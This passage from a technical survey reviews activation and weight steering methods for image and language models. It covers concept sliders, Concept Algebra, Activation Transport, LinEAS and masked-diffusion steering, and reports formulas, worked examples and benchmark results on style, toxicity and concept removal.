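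| Concept | Prompt-to-Prompt | Composition | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.10 / 0.15 | 3.14 / 0.13 | 3.93 / 0.06 |
| Hair | 3.45 / 0.15 | 5.14 / 0.15 | 5.59 / 0.10 |
| Sky | 0.43 / 0.15 | 1.55 / 0.14 | 1.56 / 0.13 |
| Rust | 7.67 / 0.25 | 6.67 / 0.18 | 7.60 / 0.09 |

The slider outperformed composition most clearly on age. For the sky it was only slightly better, perhaps because a change of weather affects much of the picture whichever method produces it.

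They also measured interference, the share of images in which editing age changed the person's race or gender:

| Method | CLIP change | LPIPS | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Slider without preservation prompts | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Slider without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Composition | 3.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

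Without preservation prompts, the slider changed race or gender about as often as the two prompt-based methods and preserved the picture slightly less well. Low entanglement therefore came mainly from the choice of contrast rather than from using a LoRA. The comparison also favours the slider because the other methods had no list of attributes to preserve, although composition could have used one.

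The low-rank limit also helped. Training full matrices instead of low-rank ones nearly doubled the interference and almost quadrupled LPIPS. Gandikota and colleagues think the limit restricts training to the smallest set of changes that expresses the concept.

Even the full slider changed race or gender in about one image in ten. Someone also has to choose by hand which attributes to preserve, and any they overlook are unprotected. Gandikota and colleagues would prefer to automate this choice.

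### Sliders from pairs of images

Some visual changes are hard to put into words, such as a slightly different eyebrow shape. For these, Gandikota and colleagues train a slider on pairs of images, xᴬ before the change and xᴮ after it. They add noise ε to both and reduce

‖ε̂₋(xᴬₜ) − ε‖² + ‖ε̂₊(xᴮₜ) − ε‖²

where ε̂₋ and ε̂₊ are the predictions with the slider at a negative and a positive scale. The target here is the noise that they actually added, so the frozen model no longer acts as a teacher.

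Using the scale's two signs isolates the difference between the images, because reversing the scale roughly reverses the slider's effect on the prediction. The slider can therefore learn a difference in eye size between the images, but it can't easily learn the hair colour they share, since that would require the same change at both signs.

A slider trained on pairs with different eye sizes enlarged the average eye area by 175%, close to the 184% in the training pairs, with an LPIPS of 0.06. Textual Inversion and Custom Diffusion, which teach a model new concepts from example pictures, increased eye area by 81% and 97%, with LPIPS above 0.2. They also picked up irrelevant features of the training faces, such as blue eyes or blonde hair.

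The image-pair method can also transfer controls from a GAN. Gandikota and colleagues used the method of Wu and colleagues to find three StyleGAN channels, which control the cheekbones, the width of the left side of the face and the distance between the eyes. They changed one channel at a time and used the before-and-after pictures as pairs to train sliders in Stable Diffusion. They did not transfer any vectors, because the two models' internal spaces have no common coordinates. The evidence that the transfer works consists of example images.

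### Hands, repairs and fifty sliders at once

Image models of the time often drew hands with missing or extra fingers. Gandikota and colleagues trained a slider towards a prompt for realistic hands with five fingers and away from one for poorly drawn, distorted hands. Raters found faulty hands in 62% of 150 pictures that Stable Diffusion XL made without the slider, and in 22% of 150 pictures made with it from the same prompts and starting noise. The training used no pictures of hands other than the model's own, so Stable Diffusion XL could evidently draw better hands than it usually did.

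The researchers trained a more general "repair" slider the same way, and raters judged its pictures more realistic in 80% of 250 pairs. FID, however, improved when the researchers moved the slider towards distortion, so it is a poor substitute for human judgement, at least for this kind of edit.

Because each slider is a small addition to the weights, users can combine several by adding them:

W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂ + …

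Gandikota and colleagues show pictures with up to 50 sliders applied at once and report no loss of quality. Together, the prompts behind these sliders contain far more than 77 tokens, the most that Stable Diffusion XL accepts in one prompt. But they trained each slider separately, so nothing in the training prevents two sliders from interfering. The paper gives no figures for interference in large combinations.

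### The same objective in a language model

LoRRA, which Zou and colleagues had published a month earlier, has nearly the same training objective. Write M for the frozen model and M′ for the model with the LoRA. LoRRA trains the activations R on a text x towards

R(M′, x) → R(M, x) + α(R(M, x⁺) − R(M, x⁻))

while a concept slider trains the noise prediction towards

ε̂(M′, x, c_t) → ε̂(M, x, c_t) + η(ε̂(M, x, c₊) − ε̂(M, x, c₋))

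In both language and image models, a LoRA learns to shift the frozen model's result on a neutral prompt by a multiple of the difference between its results on two opposite prompts. After training, the model produces this shift without either opposite prompt.

The main difference from LoRRA is where the training target is set. LoRRA sets targets for activations at chosen layers, which later layers turn into words. A slider has a target only for the final noise prediction, so training can produce the change anywhere the LoRA reaches. The closest equivalent in a language model would be a target for the next-token scores. Those scores cover only one token, while a noise prediction covers the whole picture, which may be why matching the output suits images better than text.

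LoRRA trains on a fixed set of instructions and responses, while a slider trains on images that the model generates during training. LoRRA also has no counterpart to preservation prompts. One could add them, for instance, by requesting truthful and untruthful answers in the same tone, so that making the model more honest doesn't also change its tone.

The slider method resembles LoRRA but was not derived from it. Gandikota and colleagues extended their own erasure formula, which predates LoRRA by seven months. They cite LoRRA in one sentence, as a way to control concepts in language models.

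### Computing the contrast during generation

*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. At each timestep, it runs the frozen model with the base prompt and with the two opposite prompts, then puts the three noise predictions into the slider formula. As with trained sliders, the first steps use only the base prompt.

FreeSliders differs from a trained slider in the same way that Zou and colleagues' contrast vector differs from LoRRA, because it computes the contrast afresh for each input instead of using a LoRA. In both cases, computing the contrast afresh worked better. On ten concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, FreeSliders scored 3.56 overall, against 3.11 for trained sliders. A LoRA has to approximate the contrast for all inputs with a few thin matrices, so some loss is to be expected.

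The overall score combines range (the difference in CLIP score between the two ends of the slider), smoothness (how evenly the concept changes in between), and preservation (the average LPIPS). FreeSliders preserved pictures better (0.018 against 0.062), and trained sliders were very slightly smoother. Most of the lead in the overall score comes from range (2.85 against 2.54), but that difference is smaller than the reported margins of error (0.86 and 0.78).

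None of these measures tracks changes in race or gender. FreeSliders uses the formula without preservation prompts, so it may have the same entanglement that Gandikota and colleagues found when they omitted those prompts. Each preserved attribute would require two runs of the network per timestep, so preserving five would raise the total from three runs to 11. With a trained slider, this extra computation happens during training.

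Generating an image takes 9.5 seconds with FreeSliders and 6.5 seconds with a trained slider, but the trained slider first needs 22 minutes of training, so training saves time overall only after about 440 images. FreeSliders is more convenient for trying a concept once, and it adapts easily to other kinds of model. Ezra and colleagues also used it to make the sea rougher in videos and to change the sound of a cat's meow. Its overall scores were again higher than those of trained sliders, at 2.70 against 2.29 for video and 2.58 against 2.20 for audio.

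#### Equal steps that give unequal changes

Ezra and colleagues object to the change in CLIP score that Gandikota and colleagues report, because it compares the original picture with only one edited version. A slider that does nothing for most of its range and then jumps can still score well. The age slider's score of 3.93 therefore shows that it reaches "old", but not that it passes evenly through middle age.

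They found that equal steps in scale often produce unequal changes in the picture, and that the useful range differs between concepts. To correct this, they first try scales up to 16 in both directions and keep the largest one at which the concept score is still high enough relative to the LPIPS distance. They then fit a curve to the concept scores and space the slider's steps so that each produces about the same change.

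This raised the overall score on images from 2.26 to 3.11 for trained sliders and from 3.04 to 3.56 for FreeSliders, so the choice of scales mattered more than the choice between the two methods. The adjustment requires 390 test images per concept and takes 31 minutes, longer than training a slider. Because it changes only the spacing between steps, it can't restore middle age if a slider's path skips it altogether, as Butt and colleagues found for straight lines in FLUX.1.

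### When the original model is a poor teacher

A slider trained on prompts can only strengthen a contrast that the frozen model already makes. This was a problem for Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026), who wanted to switch a lamp on or off in a photograph of a room in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*. FLUX.1 Kontext, a model that edits a picture according to an instruction, might brighten the lamp but leave the shadows and reflections unchanged.

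FLUX.1 Kontext is a flow-matching model. Instead of predicting the noise, it predicts a velocity, which is the direction in which to move between noise and image. The slider arithmetic works with either prediction. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), for example, describes a version of the erasure objective that uses velocities.

Golenderov and colleagues trained a LoRA on about 320 pairs of images, roughly 90% of them synthetic, showing the same room with a light on and off. They define the direction that the LoRA adds to the velocity v as

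Δ = (v(+s) − v(−s)) / 2s

where +s and −s are opposite scales of the same LoRA. If v is 5 at s = 1 and 1 at s = −1, then Δ = 2. Whatever the original model contributes at both scales cancels out. As in the image-pair version of concept sliders, the positive scale learns one state and the negative scale the other. An extra term in the loss pushes the directions for "switch on" and "switch off" to be opposites.

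Measuring the direction from the original model's prediction instead, with the LoRA at zero, gave worse results than the original model itself. The original model handled the lighting badly, so the zero setting wasn't a sensible midpoint between light and dark.

They also tried using one LoRA to switch the lamp on at a positive scale and off at a negative scale. Switching on worked as well as before, but switching off became much worse, so they trained a second LoRA for it. They attribute this to a bright lamp hiding shadows, colours and detail, which the model has to reconstruct when it switches the lamp off. Switching it on only changes what is already visible. They give no figures for these comparisons.

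The two final LoRAs had slightly higher combined scores than LightLab, a specialized lighting editor: 0.608 against 0.591 for switching lights on, and 0.531 against 0.518 for switching them off. The researchers chose the weights in the combined score and tested on example pictures that other groups had published. These leads are small, so the failure of the single signed LoRA is the more useful result. The edits produced by the two signs of a steering direction may not be equally difficult.

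### Concept Algebra

Sliders add a contrast to the noise prediction. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, instead replace the part of the prediction that expresses a concept. They work with the score, the gradient of log-probability, which is the noise prediction up to a factor that depends on the timestep. To change the sex of the person in a portrait, they do the following at every timestep:

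1. Run the model on the current noisy image with prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a man" and "a woman". The differences between the predictions span the concept's subspace.
2. Remove from the original prompt's prediction the part that lies in this subspace.
3. Put in the corresponding part of the prediction for a new prompt.

If Π is the projection onto the subspace, the edited prediction is

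(I − Π) ε̂(x, original prompt) + Π ε̂(x, new prompt)

Suppose the difference between "man" and "woman" is (1, 1), the original prompt gives the prediction (2, 0) and the new prompt gives (1, 3). The original prediction splits into (1, 1) within the subspace and (1, −1) outside it, and the new one splits into (2, 2) and (−1, 1). The edited prediction combines the original's part outside the subspace with the new one's part within it, giving (1, −1) + (2, 2) = (3, 1). Adding the two full predictions would also bring in (−1, 1), which is unrelated to the concept.

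#### Why a concept should have a subspace

Wang and colleagues derive these subspaces from probability theory. Suppose that one concept z, such as style, affects one set of features of an image, and another concept w, such as subject, affects a separate set. The probability of the image is then a product of one factor for z, one for w and one for everything else. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the score is also a sum:

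score = s_z + s_w + s₀

Changing z changes only the first term. Nothing in the argument depends on the architecture of the model.

A concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 dimensions. A concept with two values therefore needs at most one, and two prompts are enough to define it. Style has many more values, but it may consist of simpler concepts. For example, four palettes and three kinds of brushwork make 12 styles, which could need 11 dimensions. If palette and brushwork affect separate features, 3 + 2 = 5 dimensions are enough.

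Wang and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they affect the image separately in this way. Species and sex are not causally separable. Male deer have antlers and men don't, so no set of features marks an image as male regardless of species. The method failed in a test on deer and humans, as the theory predicts. Age also looks different in people and cars, and the age slider avoids this problem by taking "person" as its target concept.

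The program recomputes the linear subspace for each noisy image and timestep, so the theory doesn't imply that one fixed vector will age every face.

#### Tests and cost

For the main test, Wang and colleagues chose 49 unlikely combinations of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten raters ranked the pictures by how well they matched both the subject and the style. They preferred Concept Algebra 47.6% of the time, composition 16.4% and an ordinary prompt 16.2%, and rejected all three 19.8% of the time.

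The method can also set a concept to a mixture of values. Stable Diffusion almost always generated a man for the prompt "a portrait of a mathematician". Replacing the sex component with the one for "person" produced both men and women. Using the sex component from the average of the predictions for a male nurse and a female nurse produced androgynous figures instead.

Each timestep needs a separate run for the empty prompt, the original prompt, the new prompt and every prompt that defines the subspace. For the concept of sex, that is five runs, compared with two for ordinary guidance. Wang and colleagues call the computation "somewhat burdensome" and suggest that editing in the U-Net's bottleneck, as h-space methods do, might take much less computation.

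#### From image scores to word vectors

Concept Algebra, which Gandikota and colleagues do not cite, directly influenced the theory of language models. Victor Veitch, one of its authors, later co-wrote *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which takes its definition of a concept from Wang and colleagues and credits the work on diffusion models with inspiring it.

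They apply the definition to the last step of a language model, where a vector λ for the text so far meets a vector γ for each possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ), so for any two words

log(P("queen") / P("king")) = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

Adding a steering vector v to λ changes this number by v · (γ("queen") − γ("king")). A good gender vector makes the change positive for pairs like this one and zero for pairs that differ in some other way, such as "king" and "King".

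Park and colleagues prove that several senses of "linear" are connected. A direction shared by the differences between word vectors works as a probe on λ, and a direction shared by the differences between the vectors of contrasting texts, such as "He is the monarch" and "She is the monarch", works as a steering vector.

The directions for reading and for steering are generally different. Under some further assumptions, one can compute the steering vector from the word-pair direction d as

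v = C⁻¹d

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Multiplying by C⁻¹ corrects for the fact that word vectors vary more along some axes than others. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's results, although they studied activations in other layers.

In Llama 2 7B, 26 of 27 concepts, including gender, plural and the change from English to French, had a shared direction. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. After the words "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the gender vector at a strength of 0.2 or more changed this to "queen".

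Park and colleagues also found that separable concepts had nearly perpendicular directions when they measured angles with C⁻¹. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such right angles occur practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this finding is weak evidence for the theory. The steering results are stronger evidence, because a random vector would not reliably turn "king" into "queen".

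The theory covers only the model's last step and concepts that show in a single word. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness does not correspond to particular pairs of words. The definition therefore fits "king" and "queen" much better than honesty, which Zou and colleagues had to define through whole prompts.

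## One steering method applied to text and to images

LoRRA and concept sliders have almost the same training objective, but different groups built them for different models and scored them differently, so their results can't show how well a single method works on both text and images. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2025) by applying one method, Activation Transport, to two language models and two image models. Like a steering vector, Activation Transport changes activations during generation, but it can widen or narrow their spread as well as shift their average.

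### Why a constant shift can miss

Adding the difference of means moves every activation by the same amount, which corrects the average but leaves the spread unchanged. Rodríguez and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B's activations on toxic and non-toxic sentences and found that the spreads differed too.

Suppose one coordinate (one of the numbers in an activation) takes the values 2, 4 and 6 on toxic sentences and 1, 2 and 3 on non-toxic ones. The means are 4 and 2, so the shift subtracts 2 from the toxic values, giving 0, 2 and 4. The means now match, but 0 and 4 lie outside the non-toxic range of 1 to 3. Later layers may rarely have received such values in training, so the generated text can get worse.

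In the opposite direction, from A = (1, 2, 3) to B = (2, 4, 6), the shift gives (3, 4, 5). These values are within B's range but too close together. Activation Transport therefore gives each coordinate its own affine map, T(a) = ωa + β, and fits it as follows:

1. Record the coordinate on a few hundred source inputs and the same number of target inputs.
2. Sort both lists and pair the smallest value with the smallest, the second with the second, and so on.
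3. Fit a straight line to the pairs by least squares.

The sorting comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. If movement is measured by squared distance, the total for single numbers is smallest when they stay in order. Pairing A and B in order gives 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, while sending 1 to 6 and 3 to 2 gives 25 + 4 + 1 = 30. Since sorting creates the pairs, the inputs can be any toxic and non-toxic sentences, not just contrast pairs.

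With m_A and m_B as the two means, and both lists sorted, the line is

ω = Σ(aᵢ − m_A)(bᵢ − m_B) / Σ(aᵢ − m_A)²
β = m_B − ω · m_A

For A and B, the deviations from the mean are (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2). This gives ω = 4/2 = 2 and β = 4 − 2 × 2 = 0, so the map turns (1, 2, 3) into (2, 4, 6). The 2024 preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has a misprint that puts the squared deviations of B in the denominator. That formula would give ω = 4/8 = 0.5 and β = 3, and the result would be (3.5, 4, 4.5), even more bunched than after a constant shift. The conference version has the correct formula.

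An exact transport map would send each value to the target value of the same rank, which generally requires a curve. Storing a curve for every activation in a large model would take too much memory, whereas a line needs only two numbers. The maps for the 52 normalisation layers that Rodríguez and colleagues changed in Gemma 2 2B take up less than a megabyte. If the user fixes the strength in advance, the maps can also be merged into neighbouring weights and add no computation. A line is a reasonable choice when each distribution has a single peak, as most of the distributions the researchers examined did.

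Because the method treats each coordinate separately, it ignores how coordinates vary together. Suppose the source activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the target activations are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each coordinate takes the values 1 and −1 in both sets, so the fitted maps change nothing, even though the two sets share no points.

When removing a concept, the method leaves values outside the range of the source samples unchanged, because the fitted line is least reliable there. It also fits the maps one layer at a time, rerunning the model with the earlier maps in place before fitting the next.

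### Earlier methods as special cases

Most earlier steering methods also have the form ωa + β for each coordinate:

| Method | ω | β |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 1 | difference between one pair of prompts |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1 | difference of means |
| Contrast vector | 1 | difference computed afresh for each input |
| Inference-time intervention | 1 | probe's direction or difference of means |
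| AURA | 0 to 1, lower for neurons that detect toxicity better | 0 |
| Activation Transport | fitted | fitted |

AURA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, damps the neurons that respond most to toxic text. The methods still differ in which layers and tokens they change, so a shared formula doesn't imply similar results. The table omits projection because projection mixes coordinates. Projecting v out of an activation changes the first coordinate by an amount that depends on the second.

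The strength λ blends the original activation with the transported one:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β)

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the activations reach the fitted target. At λ = 0.5, (1, 2, 3) becomes (1.5, 3, 4.5). Rodríguez and colleagues argue that this scale is easier to interpret than the unlimited strengths of earlier methods. For a constant shift, however, ω = 1 and the formula reduces to a + λβ, which is ordinary vector addition. In that case, a strength of 1 already has a clear meaning if β is the full difference of means, but not if β is a probe's direction, whose length is arbitrary.

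The affine map makes strength 1 a better default. Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B towards seven concepts, such as football and clouds, using 700 sentences about each. The affine map worked best at a strength of about 1, where a judge model found the concept in a median of 87% of the texts. The constant shift peaked at about 2.5. The probe's direction did about as well as the affine map, but only at about 5.

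### Toxicity in two language models

In the main text test, the models continued 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, and a classifier counted the toxic continuations. The number in brackets is the best steering strength.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| Activation addition | 3.96% (0.5) | 5.57% (0.3) |
| AURA | 2.12% | 1.90% |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.74% (8) | 1.60% (3) |
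| Activation Transport, constant shift | 0.54% (1) | 1.38% (1) |
| Activation Transport, affine map | 0.56% (1) | 1.35% (1) |

The affine map cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma and 4.3 on Llama. The constant shift did equally well within the margin of error, so the stretching had no measurable benefit here. The comparison with inference-time intervention is also less impressive because Rodríguez and colleagues used the version with the probe's direction, which Li and colleagues had already found weaker than the difference of means.

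The size of the reduction depends on which model rates the texts. When a chat version of Llama 3 8B replaced the classifier as the judge, toxicity fell by a factor of 3.2 on Gemma (from 13.4% to 4.1%) and 2.2 on Llama (from 15.0% to 6.7%). Steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 points for Llama.

The same method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 25.5% to 33.2%. Inference-time intervention reached 30.1%. The constant shift reached 32.9%, so most of the gain again came from moving the average activation.

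### Styles and pink elephants in two image models

For images, Rodríguez and colleagues used FLUX.1-schnell and a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only four timesteps. They used 2,048 photo captions as source prompts and appended style tags to make the target prompts, such as "neon lights" and "androids" for cyberpunk.

For images, the researchers kept the same formula for the map. They averaged each coordinate over all positions in the picture before fitting its map, then applied the map at each position separately. They had done much the same with text, averaging over tokens. On Gemma, fitting the maps to the last token alone had reduced toxicity slightly more than averaging did (to 0.47% rather than 0.70%), but it lowered the MMLU score by another 3.4 points.

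They also had to choose again which layers to steer for each architecture. In Stable Diffusion XL they changed the normalisation layers of the U-Net. In FLUX.1 they changed the outputs of most transformer blocks but left out the last ones, because steering those damaged the images.

At strength 1, CLIP classified about 95% of Stable Diffusion XL pictures for 512 new captions as having the intended style, up from about 12%. The pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. Strength 1 also gave the highest style scores on FLUX.1, but some styles remained weak. For example, steering hardly turned a picture of a cat in a sink into a sketch or a watercolour.

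The affine map may be more useful for images than for toxicity. It gave a picture of a seaplane on a lake an art nouveau style, which the constant shift failed to do. However, this evidence comes from example pictures, and the two versions had similar overall style scores.

Other methods from language models did less well:

- Rodríguez and colleagues considered activation addition inapplicable to images. The obstacle was probably its token-by-token alignment of two prompts, not the subtraction itself, since a difference of means over 35 prompt pairs can steer PixArt-α.
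- AURA produced noisy images.
- Inference-time intervention could add styles once the researchers had averaged over positions. It worked best at strength 2 on Stable Diffusion XL and 1 on FLUX.1, but tended to exaggerate the style and distort the content.

#### Drawing what the prompt rules out

Image models often draw an object that the prompt describes as absent. When prompted for a plate of food with a pink elephant missing from it, Stable Diffusion XL drew a prominent pink elephant. Its negative prompt, a separate field for unwanted content, did not reliably prevent this.

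Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps from captions that mentioned a pink elephant, a gorilla or a white bear to the same captions without the animal. They then tested the maps on new captions that ruled the animal out. In an image of a plate of food, the elephant gradually disappeared as the strength rose from 0 to 1. Activation Transport removed the animals and damaged the rest of the picture less than inference-time intervention, which needed strengths of 4 or 5 and often failed to preserve the scene.

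It was less reliable on FLUX.1, where a white bear remained in several example pictures and a gorilla in one. Steering at full strength sometimes changed other parts of the scene in both models. This is a risk of averaging over positions, because a map for removing a gorilla acts on the whole picture, not just the part containing the gorilla.

### Training all the layers together

Activation Transport fits each layer after freezing the maps before it, so it can't correct an early map that causes trouble in a later layer. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction by training the same kind of affine maps all at once with gradient descent. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS as *LinEAS*, the name of the method.

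At each training step, source inputs pass through the steered model and target inputs through the original one. For every coordinate of every chosen layer, the algorithm sorts both lists of activations, pairs them and adds up the squared differences. It then adjusts all the maps to reduce the total. An optional penalty pushes maps towards ω = 1 and β = 0, which leave an activation unchanged.

Joint training helped most when there was little data. With only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced toxicity on Gemma 2 2B from 4.00% to 0.73%, while Activation Transport reduced it to 1.60%. On DeepSeek-7B the two methods were about equal, at 2.30% and 2.23%. LinEAS took 564 seconds to train, while Activation Transport took 16. On Qwen-7B, steering only about 1% of the activations reduced toxicity as much as steering all of them and did less harm to the model's general abilities.

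Combining two concepts is harder than steering one. Two steering vectors can be added in either order with the same result, but changing the order of two affine maps can change the result. If one map doubles a value and another adds 1, an input of 3 becomes 7 when the doubling comes first and 8 when it comes second. Activation Transport produced a single concept in 82% of texts, slightly more often than LinEAS, which did so in 73%. But when Rodríguez and colleagues applied two separately fitted maps in sequence, both concepts appeared in 1.3% of the texts with Activation Transport and in 19% with the best version of LinEAS. Asking for both concepts in the prompt worked 17% of the time.

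The LinEAS paper tested the method on images with DMD2, a diffusion model run for a single timestep so that it worked like a GAN. LinEAS had a CLIP score of 0.30 for the intended style, against 0.29 for Activation Transport. The difference was larger in a human comparison, where ten participants saw pictures from LinEAS, Activation Transport and inference-time intervention, and chose the LinEAS picture 63% of the time.

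### Tools from language-model research

*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that applies several other language-model methods to image models. One is LoReFT, which learns a small subspace of the activations and replaces the part of each activation that lies in it. Concept Algebra makes a similar replacement in the noise prediction.

Prakash and colleagues trained LoReFT on about 1,000 pairs of prompts, with and without spectacles, and applied it to the cross-attention layers of SDXL-Turbo. Steering the early part of the U-Net put spectacles on the cartoon lion Simba, but steering the last part worked best for the film character Jack Sparrow. The Jack Sparrow edit also lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the original prompt, from 0.32 to 0.25. There are too few example pictures to tell which layers would be best in general.

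The toolkit can also move a steering direction from one model to another. Prakash and colleagues trained a small network to translate bottleneck activations from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 into those of the original. They took a direction from the fine-tuned model, based on a single pair of prompts, and the translated direction made a child in the original model's image look sad. This is an easy case, because the two models differ only by a LoRA and the direction might have worked without translation. Sadeghi and Becker ran a harder test with transfers between separately trained language models.

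### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine finds a steering direction with a classifier whose boundary can be curved. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets out the method next to the difference of means:

1. Label activations 1 if the input contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and train a predictor f that compares each new activation with the labelled ones.
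2. At every example hᵢ, compute the gradient ∇f(hᵢ), the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. Average the products of these gradients with themselves:

 M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

3. Use M to make differences along the important directions count for more, train the predictor again, and repeat.
4. Take the leading eigenvector of M as the steering vector, with its sign chosen so that it points towards the concept.

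If f is linear, with f(h) = w·h, every gradient is w and the steering vector is the probe's direction. The method can also find a direction when averages don't reveal one. For example, if f(h) = h₁², the concept is present whenever the first number in h is far from zero. At (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the gradients are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). They cancel in an average, but their products with themselves do not, so M still identifies the first axis. However, a fixed vector along that axis would steer poorly, because it would strengthen the concept in one example and weaken it in the other.

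*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses these machines on language models such as Llama and Gemma. It combines predictors from many layers to detect a concept and takes steering vectors from the leading eigenvectors.

*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* applies the same idea to image models that take no prompt. It adds noise to labelled photographs, as in training, and finds the direction from the resulting activations. At the noisiest timesteps it corrects the noise instead, probably because the activations there contain too little information about the picture. It computes this correction in advance from the principal components of the target photographs and of the whole dataset. The conference version, *General and Efficient Steering of Unconditional Diffusion Models*, reports that the combination produced the intended kind of image more often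 than methods that compute a classifier's gradients at every timestep, and ran much faster. The tests included ordinary objects, face attributes and bird species.

Text models did not need this extra correction. The reason could be that images differ from text, or that these image models, unlike most language models, start from noise.

### Text produced by denoising

Masked diffusion language models help separate the two explanations because they write text by denoising. They start with a row of blanks, called masks, instead of random numbers. At each step the model predicts a token for every blank, and the sampling program makes some of these predictions permanent. The other positions stay blank, and the model predicts them again at the next step. Two such models are LLaDA, which was trained this way from scratch, and Dream-7B, which began as an ordinary left-to-right model.

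Activation Transport and the difference of means both work on this kind of text. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) steered Dream-7B towards negative sentiment. A classifier's average score for negativity rose from 0.30 without steering to 0.42 with Activation Transport and 0.44 with the difference of means, and the text stayed as fluent as without steering. The experiment used Activation Transport only at strength 0.4, so it doesn't show whether strength 1 is the best setting here too.

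A 2026 workshop paper, *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models*, reports that a related affine map improved instruction following in three masked diffusion models by 6.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The map matches averages and second moments. The paper treats projection as a special case of this map, one that separate maps for each coordinate can't express.

Versions of the affine method have therefore worked in four settings:

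| | Without repeated denoising | With repeated denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemma 2 and Llama 3, left to right | LLaDA and Dream-7B |
| Images | DMD2 in a single timestep | Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-schnell, about four timesteps |

Steering requires a choice of timesteps in both text and image diffusion models because both generate by denoising. Aigueperse and colleagues cite a study by Shnaidman and colleagues, which found that steering masked diffusion models has the most effect in the early steps. Kwon and colleagues also steered faces early in denoising. The early steps matter for slightly different reasons in text and images. In masked text, early tokens become permanent and every later prediction depends on them. In an image, the early steps settle the layout, but every part of the picture can still change until the end.

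Image steering methods are also easier to adapt to text when both models generate by denoising. *ILRR* (2026) steers masked diffusion language models by aligning their activations with those of a reference text, and relates this to guiding image generation with a reference picture.

#### Choosing which words to keep

Masked diffusion offers a way to steer that neither left-to-right text nor ordinary image diffusion has. Samplers usually make the model's most confident predictions permanent first. Aigueperse and colleagues also took account of how much each predicted token contributed to the desired result. They deleted the tokens one at a time, measured how far a classifier's score fell, rescaled these drops to between 0 and 1, and ranked the tokens by

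λ · confidence + (1 − λ) · contribution

Suppose the model predicts "the" with confidence 0.9 and "awful" with confidence 0.6, and their contributions to negative sentiment are 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the sampler keeps "the" first. At λ = 0.75, "the" scores 0.675 and "awful" scores 0.70, so the sampler keeps "awful" first, and later predictions have to fit that word.

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5, without changing activations, raised the negativity score from 0.35 to 0.63 on LLaDA and from 0.30 to 0.71 on Dream-7B, where perplexity also rose from 7.0 to 8.0. Combining the new order with activation steering gave higher scores on Dream-7B, up to 0.80.

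The method also works for goals that have no fixed direction, such as making a summary agree with its source. On LLaDA, the agreement score rose from 0.31 to 0.54, but perplexity also rose, from about 22.5 to 26.6. In one benchmark, scoring all the deletions made generation 49% slower. Using the same extra time to generate several texts and pick the best gave worse results in three of four tests. Aigueperse and colleagues did not vary the strength of activation steering, so it is unclear whether changing the order works better than increasing the steering strength.

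## Removing a concept from what a model generates

Several of the methods so far, including the vectors for PixArt-α, were worse at subtracting a concept than at adding one. Someone adding a smile chooses the face and can use any strength that looks right, but someone removing nudity wants it gone from every picture, whatever the prompt. Most prompts don't call for nudity, so the edit should usually do nothing. The right amount to subtract also varies between prompts and between parts of an image. Removing anger takes a larger correction for "a furious man" than for "an angry man", and the sky behind him needs no correction.

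### Subtracting only what is there

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, let the activation itself determine the amount. They steer the outputs of cross-attention, through which the prompt enters the image model. To remove the cartoon dog Snoopy, the method works as follows:

1. Write 50 contrast pairs of prompts, such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird), and run both prompts of each pair from the same starting noise.
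2. At each cross-attention layer and timestep, average the outputs over all patches, take the difference of means and scale it to length 1. This is the steering direction s.
3. While generating, replace the output c at every patch with c − β(s·c)s.

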